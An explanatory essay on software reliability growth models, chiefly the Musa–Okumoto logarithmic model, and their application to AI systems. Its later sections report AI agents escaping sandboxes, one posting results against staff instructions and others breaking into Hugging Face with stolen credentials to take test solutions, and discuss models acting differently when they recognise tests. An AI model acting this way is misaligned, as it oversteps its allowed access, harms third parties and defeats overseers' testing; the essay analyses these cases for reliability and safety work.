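Derek Jones, a software engineer who collects public data on programming, writes in Shape of Code's *Good enough reliability models* that there is too little data for anyone to be confident that one model consistently predicts better than another. Nearly all the data come from systems from the 1960s and 1970s, when the organisations that paid for software were also willing to pay for measurements. The 1987 textbook covered 18 models, and a 2021 paper covered 16. Jones complains that researchers keep fitting slightly modified models to a few tiny data sets, and that journals keep publishing the results. Okamura's reference list still includes Musa's 1979 collection.

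Shape of Code's *1970s the founding decade of software reliability research* (2024) describes how researchers used data that was easy to get. Those in industry used records of finished projects, and those in universities used their students' exercises. None of these early data sets was designed to answer a question about models.

The 50 data sets overlap, so they are a weaker answer to Jones than their number suggests. The 18 open-source sets come from only four projects. The system-test data include four releases of one Tandem product and three of one medical-records system, and a naval system known as NTDS seems to appear twice under different names. At least two of the sets are Musa's own. A model that suits one release of a product will probably suit the next, so the number of independent tests is well below 50.

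The margins are also less conclusive than they look. Musa–Okumoto beat Goel–Okumoto by 17 to 9 on the final count for industrial software, but the strength of that result depends on how many data sets both models got right. If Musa–Okumoto succeeded wherever Goel–Okumoto did and on eight others as well, two equally good models would produce a difference that large less than 1 per cent of the time. If the two models never succeeded on the same data set, the figure would be about 17 per cent. Both calculations treat the data sets as independent, which is a generous assumption. The lead of 17 to 14 over the inflection S-shaped model is too small to mean much, however many successes the two models shared.

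In industrial software that developers are repairing, the logarithmic curve has usually predicted better than the exponential curve of the basic model. Three different groups have found this or something close to it, using different measures, and the experiments that Nagel and her colleagues ran on repeated debugging give a reason to expect it. The difference can be large, as it was for System 1. Wagner and Fischer's comparison shows that other models can do better still, but Jones is right that the data can't be used to rank 16 or 18 models.

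Jones also concludes that no existing model can calculate reliability better than a worst-case estimate can. Shape of Code's *Deep dive looking for good enough reliability models* (2025) defines reliability as the chance of meeting a fault in an hour of operation, the period that safety standards often use. More data of the same kind wouldn't resolve this objection, because most of the failure times come from testing, and the papers he read rarely discuss how closely the tests matched customer use.

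Ullah and colleagues found that models which did well on system-test data also did well on data from customers, and they take this to justify using one model for both. But they fitted the models to each kind of data separately, and didn't use a model fitted to a product's test failures to predict how often the same product would fail for its customers. Hewlett-Packard's engineers made a similar prediction for their computer terminals, but they needed a finished product with a known failure rate in the field to get their conversion factor.

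## What an unbounded failure count means for a release decision

Under the logarithmic model, a program that keeps running is certain to fail again, however long it has been tested. The probability of no failure in a future period is e^(−m), where m is the expected number of failures in that period, and over an unlimited period m is infinite. In the basic execution time model, m is finite. The earlier example with ν0 = 100 has 0.01 expected failures left after 92 hours, so it has a 99 per cent chance of never failing again.

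No customer runs a program forever, so a team usually aims for a *failure intensity objective*, λF, at or below which it judges the software ready for release. In the logarithmic model, failure intensity keeps falling towards zero, so a program can reach any objective above zero, though this can take a very long time.

### Failures and hours still to go

Let λP be the present failure intensity. In the equation λ = λ0 e^(−θμ), raising μ by Δμ multiplies the intensity by e^(−θΔμ). Setting λP e^(−θΔμ) equal to λF and taking logarithms gives the expected number of further failures:

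Δμ = (1/θ) ln(λP/λF)

The further execution time comes from the rule that 1/λ grows by θ for every hour the program runs. It has to grow from 1/λP to 1/λF, which takes

Δτ = (1/θ)(1/λF − 1/λP)

Stanko chose the two Musa models for the Air Force partly because none of the others he evaluated had such direct equations. In the basic model, the number of further failures is (ν0/λ0)(λP − λF) and the further time is (ν0/λ0) ln(λP/λF). The table applies both pairs of formulas to the earlier example, starting from 10 failures per hour, with θ = 0.02 in the logarithmic model and ν0 = 100 in the basic model.

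| Objective (failures per hour) | Logarithmic: failures | Logarithmic: hours | Basic: failures | Basic: hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 230 | 495 | 99 | 46 |
| 0.01 | 345 | 4,995 | 99.9 | 69 |
| 0.001 | 461 | 49,995 | just under 100 | 92 |

Making the failure intensity objective ten times stricter adds 23 hours of testing in the basic model, but multiplies the testing time by ten in the logarithmic model. Running 50,000 hours of tests would take 5.7 years on one processor. A hundred processors could finish in three weeks, but only if developers could repair 461 faults in that time and install each repair on every machine at once.

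The example exaggerates the difference by giving both models the same λ0. System 1 allows a fairer comparison, since both models are fitted to the same 136 failures. At the end of the record, the logarithmic fit gives an intensity of 1.7 failures per hour and the basic fit gives 0.85, while the last ten failures came at about 1.4 per hour. Musa and Ackerman's objective for that system, 0.05 failures per hour of ordinary use, equals 0.1 per hour of testing. The program would reach that objective after another 17 hours of testing and 6 failures under the basic model, or about 410 hours and 123 failures under the logarithmic one.

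Uncertainty about θ matters much less than the choice of model. After 100 hours of the example program, a typical 95 per cent interval for θ runs from 0.016 to 0.026, so reaching 0.001 failures per hour would take about 38,000 to 62,000 more hours. Switching to the basic model changes the answer by a factor of several hundred. Stanko reports that Musa, Iannino and Okumoto found the basic model just as viable as the logarithmic one once 60 per cent of testing was over. That finding may hold for predictions within a failure record, but a strict objective usually requires extrapolating far beyond it.

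A team that does not choose a formula learns very little about its release date. If it assumes only that the failure intensity falls at a decreasing rate, Miller and Sofer's highest continuation of the curve is a constant intensity and their lowest is a straight line to zero. For the example program at 100 hours, the straight line reaches zero after another 105 hours, so the team could meet its objective in 105 hours or never. The team can narrow this range only by making stronger assumptions.

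### Deciding when to stop

Musa and Ackerman want three things settled before testing starts: which failures count, what the operational profile is, and what failure intensity the team must reach at what confidence level. The team then tests until the chosen model's upper confidence limit for the intensity at that level, and not just its best estimate, is below the objective. The limit still assumes that the model is right, an assumption that failed in their own example.

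A customer who buys finished software can avoid the growth models, because nobody repairs the program during an acceptance test. The tester runs it on inputs drawn from the operational profile and plots each failure on a chart with regions for accepting, rejecting and continuing. Under the usual settings, which Briand (2010) gives in *Introduction to Software Reliability Estimation*, the customer has a 10 per cent risk of accepting a program whose failure rate is twice the objective, and the supplier has a 10 per cent risk that the customer will reject one whose rate is half the objective. In Musa and Ackerman's example, the objective is 0.1 failures per hour. Testing continues after failures at 8 and 16 hours, but by the third failure, at 62 hours, the customer can accept the program.

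Showing that a program meets a strict failure intensity objective can take much less time than testing and repairing it until it does. If a finished program runs for 3,000 hours without failing, the customer can be 95 per cent confident that its failure intensity is below 0.001 per hour, since a program at that intensity would have only a 5 per cent chance of running that long without a failure. The example program needed about 50,000 hours of testing and repair to reach that intensity.

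### The chance of surviving a given period

Customers may care more about getting through a particular job without a failure than about the failure intensity. After τ hours of testing, the expected number of failures in the next t hours is μ(τ + t) − μ(τ). Putting this into e^(−m) makes the exponential and the logarithm cancel, and the chance of no failure is

[(1 + λ0θτ)/(1 + λ0θ(τ + t))]^(1/θ)

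After long testing the two 1s hardly matter, and λ0 drops out:

(1 + t/τ)^(−1/θ)

When t is much shorter than τ, the chance of a failure is about t/(θτ). A team that wants a 99 per cent chance of running the example program for one hour without a failure therefore needs to test it for about 1/(0.02 × 0.01), or 5,000 hours. In the basic model, 69 hours would be enough. For the same chance over a whole day, the logarithmic model requires 24 times as much testing, or about 120,000 hours.

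The formula also shows how quickly the chance of running without failure falls as the period gets longer. After 5,000 hours of testing, the program has a 37 per cent chance of running for another 100 hours without failing. Its chance of running for another 5,000 hours without failing is 2^(−50), or less than one in a million billion.

### When use far exceeds testing

Successful software soon accumulates much more running time in use than it did in testing. If a team tests a program for 5,000 hours and 1,000 customers then run it continuously for three weeks, or about 500 hours each, their total use is about 100 times the testing time.

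If developers repair every fault as it appears and each repair reaches all the customers at once, the expected number of failures in use is

(1/θ) ln(1 + 100) = 50 × 4.62 = 231

If repairs stop at release, the failure intensity stays at 1/(θτ), where τ is the execution time in hours at release. Over the next 100τ hours, the expected number of failures is 100/θ, or 5,000 if θ = 0.02, many of them caused by the same few faults recurring.

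The length of the test cancels out of both results. If testing and use both grew tenfold, the expected numbers would still be 231 and 5,000. Testing that avoids repeating common inputs reduces both numbers, because it lowers the ratio of use to equivalent testing.

Most products fall between these extremes and get occasional updates. Suppose developers collect failure reports and issue an update each time total running time doubles. The intensity is constant between updates, and each doubling produces 1/θ, or 50, failures. Six updates would keep the total to about 330. A few well-timed updates prevent most of the failures that continuous repair would prevent, provided that customers install them and they don't introduce new faults.

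Musa and Ackerman recommend choosing the objective that minimises the total cost of testing and of failures over the software's life. Suppose an hour of testing costs $100, a failure in use costs $1,000, and customers will run the example program for a million hours. If repairs stop at release, the cost in dollars of testing for τ hours is about

100τ + 1,000 × 1,000,000/(0.02τ)

The total cost is lowest, at $4.5 million, where the two terms are equal. This takes about 22,400 hours of testing and corresponds to an objective of 0.0022 failures per hour. If developers keep repairing the program after release at no extra cost, the cheapest plan is to release it after about 500 hours, and the total falls to $430,000. This is a good argument for releasing early and issuing updates, as long as no failure costs far more than $1,000.

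### Catastrophic failures

Some failures are much worse than others. Musa and Ackerman suggest sorting failures into severity classes and dividing the overall intensity among them. If a fixed share p of failures is catastrophic, and each failure falls into that class independently of the others, catastrophic failures also form a Poisson process. With continued repair, the expected number in the next t hours is

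(p/θ) ln(1 + t/τ)

The expected number of catastrophic failures also grows without limit, so the chance of never having one is zero, however small the fraction p of failures that are catastrophic. In practice the growth may hardly matter. If one failure in 1,000 is catastrophic and θ is 0.02, use would have to last nearly 500 million times as long as testing before the expected number reached 1. A program with finitely many faults would depart from the logarithmic curve before then.

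Whether repairs continue after release matters more. When execution time in use is a hundred times that in testing, the expected number of catastrophes is 0.23 if repairs continue and 5 if they stop at release. The chance of at least one catastrophe is 21 per cent with continued repairs and over 99 per cent without them.

A team can't easily measure p. Suppose the example program fails 460 times before reaching 0.001 failures per hour, and none of the failures is catastrophic. At 95 per cent confidence, p could still be as high as 0.65 per cent. At that value, the expected number of catastrophes over a hundredfold increase in use, with continued repair, would be 1.5.

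There is also little reason for the share of failures that are dangerous to stay fixed, because late failures come from different faults than early ones. Suppose the example program's only dangerous fault causes a failure about once in 10,000 hours. At the start, it accounts for one failure in 100,000. After 5,000 hours of testing, it has a 61 per cent chance of still being there, but the overall intensity has dropped to 0.01 per hour, so its expected share is about one failure in 165. A team that applied the original share to the later intensity would underestimate the rate of dangerous failures by a factor of about 600.

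The share could also fall if testers concentrate on the dangerous functions. Modeling dangerous failures separately is safer, but there are usually too few of them to fit a curve.

### The limits of testing

Some safety requirements are far stricter than those in these examples. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) cites a limit of 10^(−9) catastrophic failure conditions per hour for civil aircraft systems. At that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a 10 per cent chance of one such failure. A program with θ = 0.02 would need 1/(θλF), or about 5.7 million years, of testing and repair to reach that intensity.

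Even when the failure rate decays faster, the required testing time is still impractical. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli extrapolated the straight-line declines that Nagel and Skrivan had found in their repeated debugging. In one program each repair removed 76 per cent of the failure rate, which corresponds to a θ of 1.4. Butler and Finelli required a failure probability of 10^(−9) for a ten-hour flight, with the program receiving ten inputs per second. They calculated that the program would need 23 repairs to meet this requirement, and that the last fault would take about 340,000 years to appear. Across the six programs they examined, the wait for the last fault ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years. The formula 1/(θλF) gives a total of about 800,000 years for the program needing 23 repairs, which roughly agrees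 with their calculation.

They also considered a system that receives only one input a minute and that testers can run at 1,000 times normal speed. With a requirement of 10^(−9) failures per hour, the last wait would still be between 19 and 66 years.

Could a team stop repairing and simply watch the program run? Littlewood and Strigini analysed the best possible outcome, a test of t0 hours with no failures at all. For an observer who had no idea of the failure rate beforehand, the chance that the program will run for another t hours without failing is

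t0/(t0 + t)

A program that has run for t hours without failure has an even chance of running another t hours without failure. It must therefore run for a billion hours without failure before it has an even chance of running a billion more. This is the logarithmic model's survival formula with θ = 1, though Littlewood and Strigini derived it without assuming any repairs.

Evidence from outside the test adds limited confidence. If a development method has met its target in all n earlier projects, Littlewood and Strigini put the chance that it will do so again at (n + 1)/(n + 2), which is 92 per cent after ten successes. They also warn that a bad repair to safety-critical software can introduce a fault of any size, so testing can restore confidence only if the new version runs for a long time without failure. Growth models, including Musa and Okumoto's, treat such setbacks as part of an average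 trend.

They concluded that the obstacle is a shortage of evidence, which better statistics can't supply, and they recommended designing systems so that no single program has to be that reliable. British nuclear guidelines at the time did not let designers assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that IEC 61508, a general international standard for safety-related electronic systems, recommends statistical testing but states that ultra-high reliability is hard to demonstrate that way.

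In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) revisited their original paper after 20 years. Faster computers had made very long simulated tests possible, but the doubt had moved to the simulator and the program that decides whether each output is correct. They denied having set a universal numerical limit, since what a team can demonstrate depends on the system and the available evidence. Meanwhile, requirements had become stricter. The proposed protection system for a new British reactor had to fail no more than once in a billion demands, compared with once in ten million for the Sizewell B reactor.

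### A worst-case bound

Bishop and Bloomfield, in *A Conservative Theory for Long Term Reliability Growth Prediction*, looked for the highest failure intensity a program could have after a given amount of use. They assumed, as Miller did, that each fault causes failures at a constant rate r and that developers repair it the first time it does. After τ hours its expected contribution to the failure intensity is r e^(−rτ). A fault with a high rate has probably gone by then, and one with a low rate contributes little even if it remains. The worst rate is in between, at r = 1/τ, where the contribution is 1/(eτ). If the program started with N faults, its expected failure intensity can therefore be no higher than

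N/(eτ)

where e is 2.718. The bound doesn't depend on the individual fault rates or on the failures observed, so a team can calculate it before testing begins if it can estimate N.

Both the bound and the logarithmic model's long-run intensity, 1/(θτ), fall in proportion to 1/τ. They are equal when the number of faults, N, is e/θ, or 136 for the example program. A program with fewer faults could not follow the example's curve indefinitely. After 1,000 hours, the bound for the finite version of the example, which has 581 faults, is 0.21 failures per hour, about four times the logarithmic model's 0.05.

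The gap depends on how widely the fault rates are spread. The bound assigns every fault the worst possible rate for each time τ, while in the logarithmic model only a fraction of the faults have rates near 1/τ at that time. Bishop and Bloomfield calculated that if the rates are spread evenly over five orders of magnitude, the bound is 4.2 times too high, and they expected it to be within a factor of ten for most real software. In *Using a Log-normal Failure Rate Distribution for Worst Case Bound Reliability Prediction*, they obtained a less pessimistic bound by assuming that the logarithms of the fault rates are normally distributed.

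For System 1, setting N at 200, about one and a half times the number of faults found, gives a bound of 3.0 failures per hour at the end of the record, roughly twice the observed rate. Earlier in the record the program sometimes failed more often than the bound allows, perhaps because testers were moving to new parts of it. In a Brazilian telephone exchange, the average time between failures was sometimes more than ten times the minimum set by the bound, but it dropped when new sites began using the software in new ways.

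Littlewood and Strigini provide another way to compare the two theories. They divided the time a program had spent in testing by its estimated average wait for the next failure. For a command and control system whose failure times match System 1's, this ratio rose from 22 after 40 failures to 70 after 130. In the logarithmic model it levels off at 1/θ, or about 43 for the System 1 fit. Under Bishop and Bloomfield's assumptions it can't exceed N/e, so a ratio of 70 requires at least 191 faults. If the ratio of 70 is right, System 1 was improving more slowly towards the end than the logarithmic model allows. But the estimated waits come from a different growth model, and the last ten failures suggest a longer average wait than that model gave.

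Repairs that introduce new faults raise the bound only temporarily, because the most a new fault can contribute also shrinks as the program runs. Poor diagnosis has a lasting effect. If a fault has to cause three failures before developers find it, the bound is three times as high.

The bound is of little practical use for very strict requirements. Bishop and Bloomfield (2002), in *Worst Case Reliability Prediction Based on a Prior Estimate of Residual Defects*, calculate that reaching 10^(−9) failures per hour could take up to N/e billion hours of prior use, where N is the number of faults. Even with one fault, that is about 42,000 years.

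Counting only dangerous faults allows a stronger claim. A small safety program may well have none, so the expected number can be less than 1. If it is 0.1, the program has at least a 90 per cent chance of never failing dangerously, however long it runs. The logarithmic model can't produce such a result, because its expected number of failures grows without limit. But the evidence for the 90 per cent has to come from outside the test. By the formula that Littlewood and Strigini applied to development methods, it would take eight similar programs, all known to be free of dangerous faults.

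## Applying the model to AI systems

Musa and Okumoto developed their model for programs that people write line by line and repair one fault at a time. Most of an AI system's behaviour comes from training, in which an algorithm adjusts millions or billions of numbers, called weights, until the system does well on examples, so nobody can trace a bad answer to a particular line of code. Statisticians have nevertheless fitted the logarithmic curve to one kind of AI system, the software in autonomous cars.

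### Autonomous cars in California

California allows companies to test autonomous cars on public roads with a driver ready to take over. The companies must report every *disengagement*, an occasion when the car leaves autonomous mode because the technology fails or the driver has to take control to stay safe. They also report how far each car drives each month. *Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data* (Hong, Min and colleagues, 2021) analysed the reports of Waymo, Cruise, Pony AI and Zoox from December 2017 to November 2019.

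They treated each car's disengagements as a non-homogeneous Poisson process with intensity

λi(t) = h(t) xi(t)

where xi(t) is the distance that car i drove on day t, in thousands of miles, and h(t) is the expected number of disengagements per thousand miles on that day. For h(t) they tried the Musa–Okumoto formula, the Gompertz and Weibull formulas, whose totals level off, and a spline, which is a flexible curve joined from short pieces. The last four columns of the table show how far each curve's Akaike score was above the lowest for that company, so 0 marks the best.

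| Company | Miles driven | Disengagements | Per 1,000 miles | Musa–Okumoto | Gompertz | Weibull | Spline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 2,710,000 | 224 | 0.083 | 13.6 | 13.5 | 14.4 | 0 |
| Cruise | 1,279,000 | 154 | 0.120 | 5.2 | 1.3 | 2.2 | 0 |
| Pony AI | 191,000 | 43 | 0.225 | 20.1 | 24.8 | 19.0 | 0 |
| Zoox | 98,000 | 58 | 0.593 | 0 | 1.9 | 1.7 | 1.1 |

The Musa–Okumoto curve ranks first only for Zoox, where the best fit has θ = 0. This gives a constant rate of 0.593 disengagements per thousand miles, which is Zoox's total divided by its mileage. The formula ranks first because it needs the fewest parameters to describe software that wasn't measurably improving. For Waymo, the three formulas score within a point of each other, so the data don't show which fits best, but the spline fits far better than any of them. Pony AI's record is odd because all the disengagements in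 the first 200 days came from two cars that drove about ten miles a day.

The fitted disengagement rates fell from about 0.1 to 0.05 per thousand miles for Waymo, from 0.2 to 0.05 for Cruise, and from 10 to 0.1 for Pony AI. If each disengagement had reduced the rate by the same percentage, as in the logarithmic model, the reduction would be about 0.3% for Waymo, 0.9% for Cruise, and 10% for Pony AI.

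This analysis models improvement over calendar time, whereas Musa and Okumoto intended execution time. Mileage scales the number of disengagements expected on a given day, but h(t) falls with the calendar, so a company that left its cars in the garage for a year would appear to improve as much as one that drove them. If failures lead to repairs, improvement should depend on miles driven. However, Waymo also tested in other states, so its California miles would have been an incomplete measure of its driving.

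In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) reanalysed the same reports by month. They found that the variance of Waymo's monthly counts was about twice what it would be in a Poisson process, and that Pony AI's was about three times. Disengagements therefore came in clusters, perhaps because the companies changed routes or cars. After widening the margins of error to allow for this, they estimated that disengagements per mile fell by 7 per cent a month for Cruise and 14 per cent for Pony AI. Waymo's estimated fall of 2 per cent a month could have been due to chance. The earlier analysis, which assumed Poisson counts, had reported improvement for Waymo too.

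Both analyses describe past disengagements without testing a forecast. Disengagements are also an imperfect measure of failure, because a nervous driver causes more of them than a relaxed one, and dangerous behavior by the car isn't counted if the driver doesn't intervene.

### Service outages and the missing language-model data

*Evaluation of a Foundational Model and Stochastic Models* (Yim, 2025) examines seven years of outages in machine-learning services used by billions of devices. Developers update these services daily or weekly, adding new faults while removing old ones, so Yim argues that models with a fixed total of faults and a single parameter are too simple. The logarithmic model has two parameters and no fixed total, so neither objection applies to it. It still doesn't suit these data well, because its failure intensity can only fall, while the monthly number of outages rose,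 fell and held steady at different times.

Yim fitted 56 standard probability distributions to the outages, but not the logarithmic model, and then forecast each month from the months before it. A neural network trained on many kinds of time series had an average error 1.3 per cent smaller than that of a plain average of the previous six months. Over the last two years of data, a plain average did better than the network. A moving average was hard to beat, so the outages probably did not follow a steady growth curve.

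Machine learning caused only 2.9 per cent of the outages in the last three years. Experiments caused 18.6 per cent and data problems 11.3 per cent, and more than half had no label. The record therefore mostly reflects the difficulty of running a large online service. The same is true of the record in *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu, 2025), which covers 156 serious incidents in services that run language models. A *language model* is a system trained on large amounts of text to produce a likely continuation, which lets it answer questions and follow instructions.

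Nobody appears to have published a fit of the Musa–Okumoto model to the wrong or harmful behaviour of a language model, although an obscure one may exist. Pan and colleagues think the standard Poisson and growth models could be applied to such behaviour, but say that no public field record gives each failure along with the amount of use, the software version and the repairs. Public collections of AI incidents describe what went wrong but not how often the systems were used, so they can't be used to calculate a failure rate.

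### Defining failures and measuring use

Musa let the customer decide what counted as a failure. But a language model accepts any text, and no customer can specify in advance the acceptable answers to every possible question. Pan and colleagues propose defining failures separately for each system and its intended use. Their definition covers wrong answers, unauthorised actions, privacy breaches, and correct answers that rest on invalid reasoning. A system that reports it can't support an answer and refers the question to a person has succeeded. Two teams with different definitions would estimate different values of λ0 and θ for the same system.

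Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same question can get a good answer 999 times and a bad one the next. A Poisson model can accommodate this, because a question's failure rate is its frequency multiplied by its chance of a bad answer. But the randomness makes repairs harder to check. If a system answers a question badly once in 1,000 attempts on average, it has about a 90 per cent chance of answering it correctly 100 times in a row without any repair.

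Processor time is a poor measure of use for AI systems, because a faster chip produces more answers per hour. Counting queries is a reasonable substitute when the system answers questions. It works less well for an *agent*, a language model that can run programs, search the internet and take many steps on its own, because one request may take a minute or a week. Pan and colleagues suggest counting task-hours or calls to tools.

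Even task-hours can be misleading. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an agent that staff had told to post its results only on the company's internal messaging service, although the task instructions said to submit them to a public website. After an hour, the agent found a weakness in its *sandbox*, the closed environment meant to contain it, and submitted the results to the website. Earlier systems had given up. Sixty one-minute tests would never have produced this failure, although they add up to the same hour. The mix of task lengths is therefore part of an agent's operational profile.

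Failures of AI systems may also depend on one another. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents built on the same language model tended to fail together. They also describe a simulation in which Fenglian Pan and others (2024) injected errors into parts of an autonomous car's perception software. Poisson models that treated the parts separately fitted poorly, because an error in one part caused errors in others. A logarithmic curve might still describe the average number of failures, but a margin of error based on Poisson counts would be too narrow.

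### What retraining repairs

Correcting the fee calculation in a payment machine leaves the rest of the program unchanged, but retraining a language model changes weights that affect many kinds of answers. Retraining can fix a whole class of failures at once, or bring back failures that the developers thought they had fixed. Pan and colleagues give the example of an image classifier that Zakaria Faddi and others retrained while attacking it with altered pictures. Its accuracy sometimes fell before recovering.

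The Musa–Okumoto model can tolerate a few bad repairs because θ describes the average effect of many. Fifty small repairs that include three bad ones still come out close to the average. A single retraining run that replaces those fifty may succeed or fail as a whole, and an average over other runs is little help in predicting which will happen. The new version needs its own λ0, and its developers can't assume that the old version's hours of testing still count. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* similarly concedes that lessons from earlier systems and training methods are useful but not definitive for later ones.

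Pan and colleagues recommend treating each update as a repair and comparing the failure rate before and after it. This takes a lot of data. If the old version failed 20 times in 10,000 tasks and the new one fails 10 times in another 10,000, the observed failure rate has halved. Even if the update had no effect on the true rate, there would be a 5 per cent chance of a split at least that favourable to the new version.

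Developers can also add controls outside the language model, such as a filter that blocks certain actions. These are closer to conventional repairs because they don't change the model's weights. OpenAI used both training and outside controls after its long-running agent misbehaved in several ways that existing tests had missed. It suspended access, built new tests from the failures, trained the agent to remember instructions for longer, and added a monitor that follows the whole task and can pause it. Staff then replayed a small set of situations where the agent had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and staff judged the ones they missed to be of low severity.

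This is some evidence that repairs work, but OpenAI gives no counts, so nobody can calculate θ from it. The replays also show the problem with random behaviour, because the agent didn't always attempt the bad action again.

### Users, attackers and tests

The logarithmic model assumes that the operational profile stays the same. Giving an agent access to email or a new collection of documents changes that profile immediately. An agent's actions also affect its later inputs, so an agent that keeps trying after an obstacle will meet situations that a less persistent one never reaches, even if their users make identical requests.

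Attackers deliberately change the operational profile. Suppose ordinary users send a certain harmful prompt once in a billion queries, and the system handles 100 million queries a day, so the prompt arrives about once every ten days. If someone publishes it and 1,000 people a day try it, the failures it causes become 10,000 times as frequent, although the system hasn't changed. Security faults in ordinary software behave the same way. Miller's derivation of the logarithm gives each fault a constant rate, so it doesn't cover either case.

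A language model may also behave differently when there are signs that it is being tested, which researchers call *evaluation awareness*. An ordinary program does this only if someone programs it to. In September 2026, OpenAI proposed that developers track how often their systems recognise tests and set thresholds beyond which work must stop, according to *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* in The Indian Express.

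The effect on a reliability estimate could be large. A system might fail on one real task in 1,000 but never fail when it recognises a test. If it recognises 90 per cent of tests, the testers will measure one failure in 10,000 tasks. If further training raises that figure to 99 per cent, they will measure one in 100,000. The measured failure intensity will have fallen tenfold, and a logarithmic curve may fit the decline well, but users will see no improvement. Longer tests would make the estimate more precise without removing this bias.

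Hewlett-Packard's engineers also had a failure rate in testing that was very different from the rate in use, but they could reuse the factor for converting one to the other on a second terminal. A language model's conversion factor might change with every round of training. The safest way to find it is to count failures in real use, starting with a small group of users whom the developer can monitor closely.

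### Forecasting failures before they happen

Growth models are fitted only to failures, so a test without any provides almost no data. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) describes a way to use queries that didn't fail, based on each query's *elicitation probability*, the chance that it produces a particular unwanted behaviour. A language model calculates probabilities for each word it might write next, so testers can sometimes work out that a specific bad answer has a one-in-a-million chance without waiting for it to appear.

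Most queries have a tiny elicitation probability, and the danger comes from the few with the highest. Jones and colleagues found that the highest probabilities in a sample grow predictably with sample size. This let them forecast behaviours such as helping with dangerous chemical synthesis, or acting to gain power, for up to 1,000 times as many queries as they had tested.

A simplified example shows why this helps. Suppose the highest elicitation probability is typically one in 100,000 among 1,000 queries and one in 10,000 among 10,000 queries, and that it keeps growing in proportion to the number of queries. Among 10 million queries, the one with the highest probability would produce the behaviour about one time in ten. If testers ran 10,000 queries once each and read the answers, they would have about a one in 500 chance of seeing the behaviour. Users sending 10 million queries should see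 it about twice.

Unlike Musa and Okumoto's model, Jones and colleagues' approach forecasts the failures of a system that is not being repaired. Miller and Sofer's experiments with failure curves are a reason for caution about any extrapolation, but Jones and colleagues checked their forecasts against behaviour at larger scale, which is more than anyone has done for the logarithmic model on language models. The forecasts still require someone to name the unwanted behaviour in advance, and they depend on the test queries resembling those in use.

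### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, several of OpenAI's systems broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while OpenAI was testing how well they could carry out cyberattacks. OpenAI (2026) published preliminary findings that month. The systems were supposed to work in an isolated environment, with network access only for installing software packages through an intermediary program. They found a previously unknown flaw in that program and used it to reach the internet. They then inferred that Hugging Face might hold the solutions to the test, and used stolen credentials and further flaws to take the solutions from its production database.

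The testers were measuring the systems' skill at attacking computers and relied on the sandbox's isolation to keep the attacks harmless. A low failure rate measured inside the sandbox would not have helped predict what happened once the systems got out. OpenAI had already developed monitoring for its long-running agent, but it deliberately left those safeguards off for this test, so the copies that failed ran without the repair.

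The logarithmic model also assumes that developers respond to every failure. In a technical report released in August, OpenAI admitted that it had missed or failed to act on several earlier signs that its systems were exploiting security flaws and escaping from test environments, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Those escapes were failures that should have led to repairs.

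One incident isn't enough to estimate the rate of such break-ins. Even with an exact count of the hours of comparable testing, a single event is consistent with an expected number anywhere from about 0.03 to 5.6.

### "All known failures fixed"

A developer might tell the public that it has fixed every failure it knows about. In the Musa–Okumoto model, this is true throughout testing, because developers repair each fault as soon as it appears. It is true on the first day, when the failure intensity is highest, and still true after years of work. The statement therefore gives no information about how often the system will fail, even if every assumption of the model holds.

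A failure rate over a stated amount of use is much more informative. For example, a developer could report that one version of an agent, with a fixed set of tools, had completed 300,000 representative tasks without a serious failure. At 95 per cent confidence, its rate of serious failures would then be below one in 100,000 tasks. This claim doesn't require the logarithmic curve, but it does require a frozen version, a definition of serious failure, a sample of tasks that matches real use, and an agent that behaves the same way in tests as in real use.

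A rate of one serious failure in 100,000 tasks could still mean 1,000 serious failures in 100 million tasks. The developer would need to run about 5.8 billion test tasks without a serious failure to be 95 per cent confident that 100 million tasks had at least a 95 per cent chance of producing none.

### Small steps and severe failures

OpenAI concludes from its long-running agent that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour, so developers should release systems to a few users, monitor the systems, and fix problems before giving more people access. If repairs work as the logarithmic model assumes, the model supports this approach, because updating a system each time its total use doubles prevents most of the failures that would occur without repairs. Early use also reveals the real operational profile, which testers would otherwise have to guess.

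But this argument assumes that a developer can learn from any failure and carry on, which isn't true if the harm is severe enough. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's rules for dangerous capabilities, counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. Suppose a failure of that size would cost $200 billion, and an agent has one chance in 10 billion of causing it on each task. Over 100 million tasks a year, the expected cost is $2 billion a year. Showing by testing, with 95 per cent confidence, that the chance is no higher than one in 10 billion would take about 30 billion tasks without a severe failure, or 300 years of use. Even if forecasts like those of Jones and colleagues worked for agents and extended to 1,000 times the number of tasks tested, the test would still need about 30 million tasks.

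People who favour small steps can reply that severe failures often follow milder ones. OpenAI's long-running agent escaped from a sandbox and did little damage, and the company paused access to it. The escapes before the Hugging Face break-in could have served as a similar warning. This reply works for failures that build up gradually, as long as the developer records the mild ones and acts on them, but it doesn't help if the first failure of a new kind is already severe. To guard against that, developers have to limit what the system can do, and justify those limits without waiting for failure data.

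### What developers propose to show

Companies in other dangerous industries write a *safety case* for a product. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines this as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. A failure rate could be one piece of evidence in such an argument, alongside evidence about the system's design and the barriers around it.

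OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, says developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing to train their most advanced systems by reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning rewards successful attempts at a task, but it can also reward cheating. OpenAI says it is working towards full safety cases, but concedes that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power will be difficult because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

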